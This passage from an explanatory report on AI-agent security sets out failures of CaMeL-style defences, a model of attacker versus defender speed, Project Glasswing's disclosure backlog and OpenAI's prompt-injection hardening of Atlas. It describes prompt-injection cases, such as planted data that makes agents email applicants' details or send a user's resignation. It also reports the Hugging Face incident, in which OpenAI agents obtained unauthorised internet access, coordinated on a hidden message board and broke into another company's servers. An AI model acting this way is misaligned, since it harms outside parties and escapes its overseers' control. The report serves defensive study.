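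Defenders can sometimes replace a vague outcome with an exact one. A company can keep backups that no program can change for 30 days, which limits the damage from ransomware without having to define ransomware. The office could require a phone call before it pays a new bank account, so a false summary alone can't redirect a payment. For spam, the exact rule would be to accept mail only from known senders, but then new customers couldn't write to the office.

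How well a policy works depends on the agent's tools as well as its task. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but clicks are harder to check. Foerster and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. A click at a given position might log the user in or delete a file, so the position isn't enough to determine whether a policy should allow it. The planner also has to include branches for screens it can't see, and its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still place a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement and lead the agent to a malicious site, because closing cookie notices was already part of the plan.

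### When the assumptions fail

A system can satisfy its stated security property and still fail to protect the office's invoices. CaMeL, for example, assumes that everything in the user's request is trustworthy, so if an employee pastes a hostile email into the request, the planner will read it as trusted input.

The same thing can happen without any mistake by the user when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked the first, a coordinator, to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The coordinator got the data from a second agent, which looked it up in a database where the researchers had planted a hostile instruction. Both agents treated the instruction as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into a message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planner read the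 hostile instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the rules didn't cover messages between agents. The researchers' repair sends instructions and data separately and keeps any text from a tool out of the instructions. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had CaMeL, and none with the repair. The 0.2% alone might have made the original design look nearly perfect, although an attack aimed at the gap could get through it.

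The interpreter may also contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into text, the result could lose the untrusted tag. They also found a way to leak secrets through steps that a program skips. Suppose a program labels a customer "rich" and changes the label only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter doesn't mark the label as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high. An honest planner has little reason to write such a program, but the example shows how easily a tracking system can miss a leak.

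Approvals depend on people paying attention. Willison worries that users who are repeatedly asked for permission will start agreeing to every request, and mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jetlagged. An outsider who can't get past the interpreter can register an address that looks like a client's and hope a busy employee approves it.

The approved list can also become wrong without anyone at the office making a mistake. If a fraudster takes over a client's email account, the assistant will send that client's invoices to the usual address, as the policy allows, and the fraudster will read them. The interpreter can't detect this because the address hasn't changed. The office has to learn of the takeover some other way, perhaps from the client, and then remove the address from the list.

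## Whether automated attackers outpace human-paced defence

An office will keep sending invoices to a client's email account until it learns that a fraudster has taken the account over. The damage depends on how long the office takes to find out and react, and on how soon an attacker finds another way in. AI can shorten both times, so a defender needs to know which is falling faster.

### The share of time a defence is open

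Suppose attackers take an average of *A* days to break a defence after each repair, and defenders take an average of *R* days to repair it after each break. The average cycle then lasts *A* + *R* days, and the defence is broken for *R* of them, or *R*/(*A* + *R*) of the time.

| Days to break (*A*) | Days to repair (*R*) | Share of time open | Breaks per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10 | 25% | 9 |
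| 3 | 10 | 77% | 28 |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 91 |

If attackers become ten times faster, the exposure rises from 25% to 77%. If defenders then speed up by the same factor, it returns to 25%, because the share depends only on the ratio of *A* to *R*. But the last row has ten times as many breaks per year as the first. The extra breaks may not matter much for spam, since a filter that is open for a quarter of the year lets through about the same amount of mail whether the gaps are long or short. They matter a great deal if an attacker can copy every invoice in an hour.

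The model assumes that attackers use a hole as soon as they find it, that a repair closes it for everyone at once, and that the next hole is no harder to find than the last. It also assumes that only one hole is open at a time, which is often wrong. If new holes appear at random every *A* days on average, and defenders can work on any number at once, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − e^(−*R*/*A*), which is 28% for the first and last rows of the table and 96% for the middle one.

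Defenders who can repair only one hole at a time may never catch up. If a new hole appears every three days and each repair takes ten days, then ten holes appear each month and the defenders close three, so the backlog grows by seven a month.

### Where the repair time goes

The repair time *R* includes detection, diagnosis, and writing, testing and installing the repair. AI shortens some of these steps much more than others.

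Defenders can't respond to a flaw until they know about it. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a flaw in VMware vCenter, software for managing virtual servers, since at least early September. The vendor released a fix more than two months later.

AI can write repairs quickly. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now offers paying customers patches from AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. This shortens *R* only for customers willing to do the testing themselves.

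Administrators have good reason to test updates. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that one of Microsoft's April security updates could put some servers into a restart loop, and that Microsoft had to issue another update to fix it. The article also reports that Oracle has moved its main security updates from every three months to every month. If fixes are ready at random times, this cuts their average wait for release from about 45 days to about 15.

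AI also creates more testing work because it finds so many flaws. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft had released over 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Administrators therefore had more than four times as many fixes to handle each month.

The time it takes to install security fixes varies widely. In October 2026, a researcher showed that anyone could work out the secret keys behind eight certificates from an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites. Hackaday's October edition of *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, in under three. Both could update their users' browsers automatically, but other software that trusted the certificates may take far longer. Even urgent fixes often do nothing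 until someone installs them, and the security company Tenable finds that organisations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help defenders find flaws before attackers did. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could search their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

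Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had told their maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Anthropic reports that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably excludes unpatched flaws, so the typical wait was probably longer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

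Anthropic keeps a public count of flaws of all severities. The table compares the figures from May and November. Coopersmith (2026) shared the May figures with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source projects with a reported flaw | 281 | 680 |
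| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The backlog tripled, much as the model predicts for defenders who can't repair holes as fast as they appear. Anthropic had about 30,000 other candidate flaws it hadn't reported, and says human review is the limiting step.

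In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that it was too early to judge, because the convention is to give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. By November, that explanation no longer applied to the early reports, because the 90 days had passed. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched fewer than 40% of those flaws in more than five months.

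Many of the reports may not need a patch, though. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without an outside check. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. His tools included a scanner that Anthropic had released in October. It lets maintainers request a search and shifts the work of diagnosing the results to them.

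Outsiders can't check all of Anthropic's figures. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in November. The ledger had also fallen short of Anthropic's dashboard in September, when it listed 202 and the dashboard gave 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The ledger may lag because Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw only once its disclosure period ends. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% of them those ratings. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained about the withheld details in May, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data".

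Organisations that own the code they search seem to repair it much faster. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool, which finds flaws and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies could change their own code without first getting a busy volunteer to read a report.

### The Atlas response loop

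A company that runs its own AI service can also install fixes faster. OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, has an AI agent that can click, type and send email on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company looks for attacks on the agent and repairs the weaknesses it finds.

OpenAI trained an attacker that, like GPT-Red, tests and revises its prompt injections before submitting a final version. In one case, it planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

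When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and may also change the agent's instructions or the monitoring around it. OpenAI had already given all Atlas users a version of the agent trained this way. OpenAI can also imitate attacks it sees outsiders using and put them through the same process.

In the exposure model, this should lengthen *A* because OpenAI removes some weaknesses before outsiders find them. It should also shorten *R* because users get the repaired model without having to test a patch. OpenAI also thinks it can find attacks faster than outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning, knows the defences in detail and has a lot of computing power. This is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report how long the process takes or how often outsiders find an attack first, so nobody else can calculate Atlas's exposure.

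OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". He and colleagues' results suggest that running the loop of attack and defence faster will help only if the attacks are varied enough.

### How fast attackers are improving

Attackers can automate much of their trial and error because it is easy to check whether an attack succeeded. In 2025 a crowd of people did better than automated search against language-model defences, but in 2026 GPT-Red outperformed human testers.

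The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's earlier estimate was 8 months, so the implied yearly growth rose from just under threefold to nearly sixfold. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

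These figures don't translate directly into *A*, because a model that can complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily find the next hole sooner. If *A* did fall sixfold in a year, from 30 days to 5, a defence with a ten-day repair time would be open 67% of the time instead of 25%. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure the top models well. AISI's simulated company networks also have no active defenders.

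Attackers may not have access to the best models, since companies can monitor and ban their users. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

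AISI regards this gap of four to seven months as preparation time for defenders. If it held for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which date from April 2026, open-weight models would match them between August and November. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether they will. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested one candidate, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest closed models. But the test came only about three months after April, so the estimated gap could still be right.

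Attackers have also begun to automate turning published patches into attacks. In November 2026, Google described a server running software that compared web programs before and after each security update, worked out what the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it without human approval. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process. However, NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google hasn't clearly linked the stolen data on the server to any attack the software wrote.

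A patch shows attackers where the old flaw was, so they race to exploit it before users install the fix. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, says a patch "only protects you once you've installed it". Comparing the versions of a program before and after a patch used to be slow, as Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains, and it gives an AI much less to read than a search for an unknown flaw. The rest of an operation can be quick too. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a campaign to steal login details in under six hours.

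Data on real attacks are less alarming. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's public listing to VulnCheck's first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of listing held steady at roughly 200, even as the number of listed flaws rose.

Of the flaws that VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited in 2024, attackers had used 23.6% on or before the day they were listed. That share rose to 28.96% in 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), and fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* also found evidence of real attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools. VulnCheck warns that this evidence often appears long after a flaw is listed, so the counts for 2026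 will probably rise.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Although no criminal directed the models and OpenAI was running them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, the incident shows how quickly automated attackers can get past a repair. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

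| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 May | An AI agent gets internet access that it isn't supposed to have |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected system, and agents regain internet access the same day |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and expand their access |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert prompts an investigation |

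The rebuild took about three days. The security incident came 40 days after the first unauthorised access, and the alert came 11 days after the rebuild. If *A* was at most one day and detection alone took 11 days, the system was open for at least 92% of that cycle. These figures come from a single incident, so they aren't reliable averages.

A team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't realise how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. AI monitoring, for which OpenAI now plans to use more computing power, might have raised an alert sooner, but someone would still have had to recognise what the alert meant.

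The agents shared their discoveries quickly. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In his summary of their report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. After one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the evidence on detection times comes from OpenAI.

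Having more attackers can shorten *A* even if each works no faster. Suppose one attacker takes 300 days on average to find a hole, with the same chance of success each day. If 100 such attackers search independently, the first will find one in three days on average. If that attacker shares it, all 100 can use it.

### Who gains from the extra speed

According to Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google thinks attackers will gain unless defence also becomes automatic, because defending at human speed against threats at machine speed isn't feasible. Google sells automated security services, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But slow patch installation does seem to be a real weakness, since a patch may help attackers more than it helps an owner who needs a month to install it.

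If Google is right, the time between a patch and the first attack should fall faster than the time owners take to install the patch, and more break-ins should use flaws that already have a patch. VulnCheck's drop from 120 days to 80 is some evidence for this, though VulnCheck counts from when a flaw is listed, not from when it is patched. The steady number of early attacks is evidence against it.

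Others expect defenders to gain because they can search their own systems first. A developer has the source code, may get the strongest models months before criminals do, and can remove a flaw before releasing the program. Garrity, a severe critic of Glasswing, still thinks AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that an earlier Claude model had found 22 flaws in two weeks. Attackers built an exploit with AI's help, and Google believes it may have prevented a large attack by discovering the exploit before they could use it.

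The head start is useful only if defenders finish their repairs before it ends. Open-weight models trail by four to seven months, and after five months maintainers had patched fewer than 40% of the flaws in Anthropic's early reports. Other people may find an unpatched flaw in the meantime. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, say that several times a researcher has independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

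This view would gain support if repeated AI searches of a program found fewer serious flaws each time and attackers rarely found one that the searches had missed. The share of exploited flaws that attackers are already using by the day the flaws are listed should also keep falling. That share fell in the first half of 2026, but only to about its 2024 level. Prompt injection may be a harder case, because nobody knows whether a language model has a limited number of weaknesses that defenders could eventually exhaust.

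The balance may also barely change. Attackers and defenders can use similar models, and Montenegro expects better ones to widen the gap between attack and defence about as often as they narrow it. In that case *A* and *R* would both fall, and the share of time a defence is open would stay about the same. There would be more breaks, though shorter ones, so owners would still be worse off if attackers could do their damage in minutes.

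To confirm this, someone would have to measure both times for the same defence over several years. A steady number of successful attacks isn't enough, because the number could also stay steady if neither side had become faster. OpenAI could provide good evidence by publishing, for each new kind of attack on Atlas, when its own attacker found it, when outsiders first used it and when all users had the fix.
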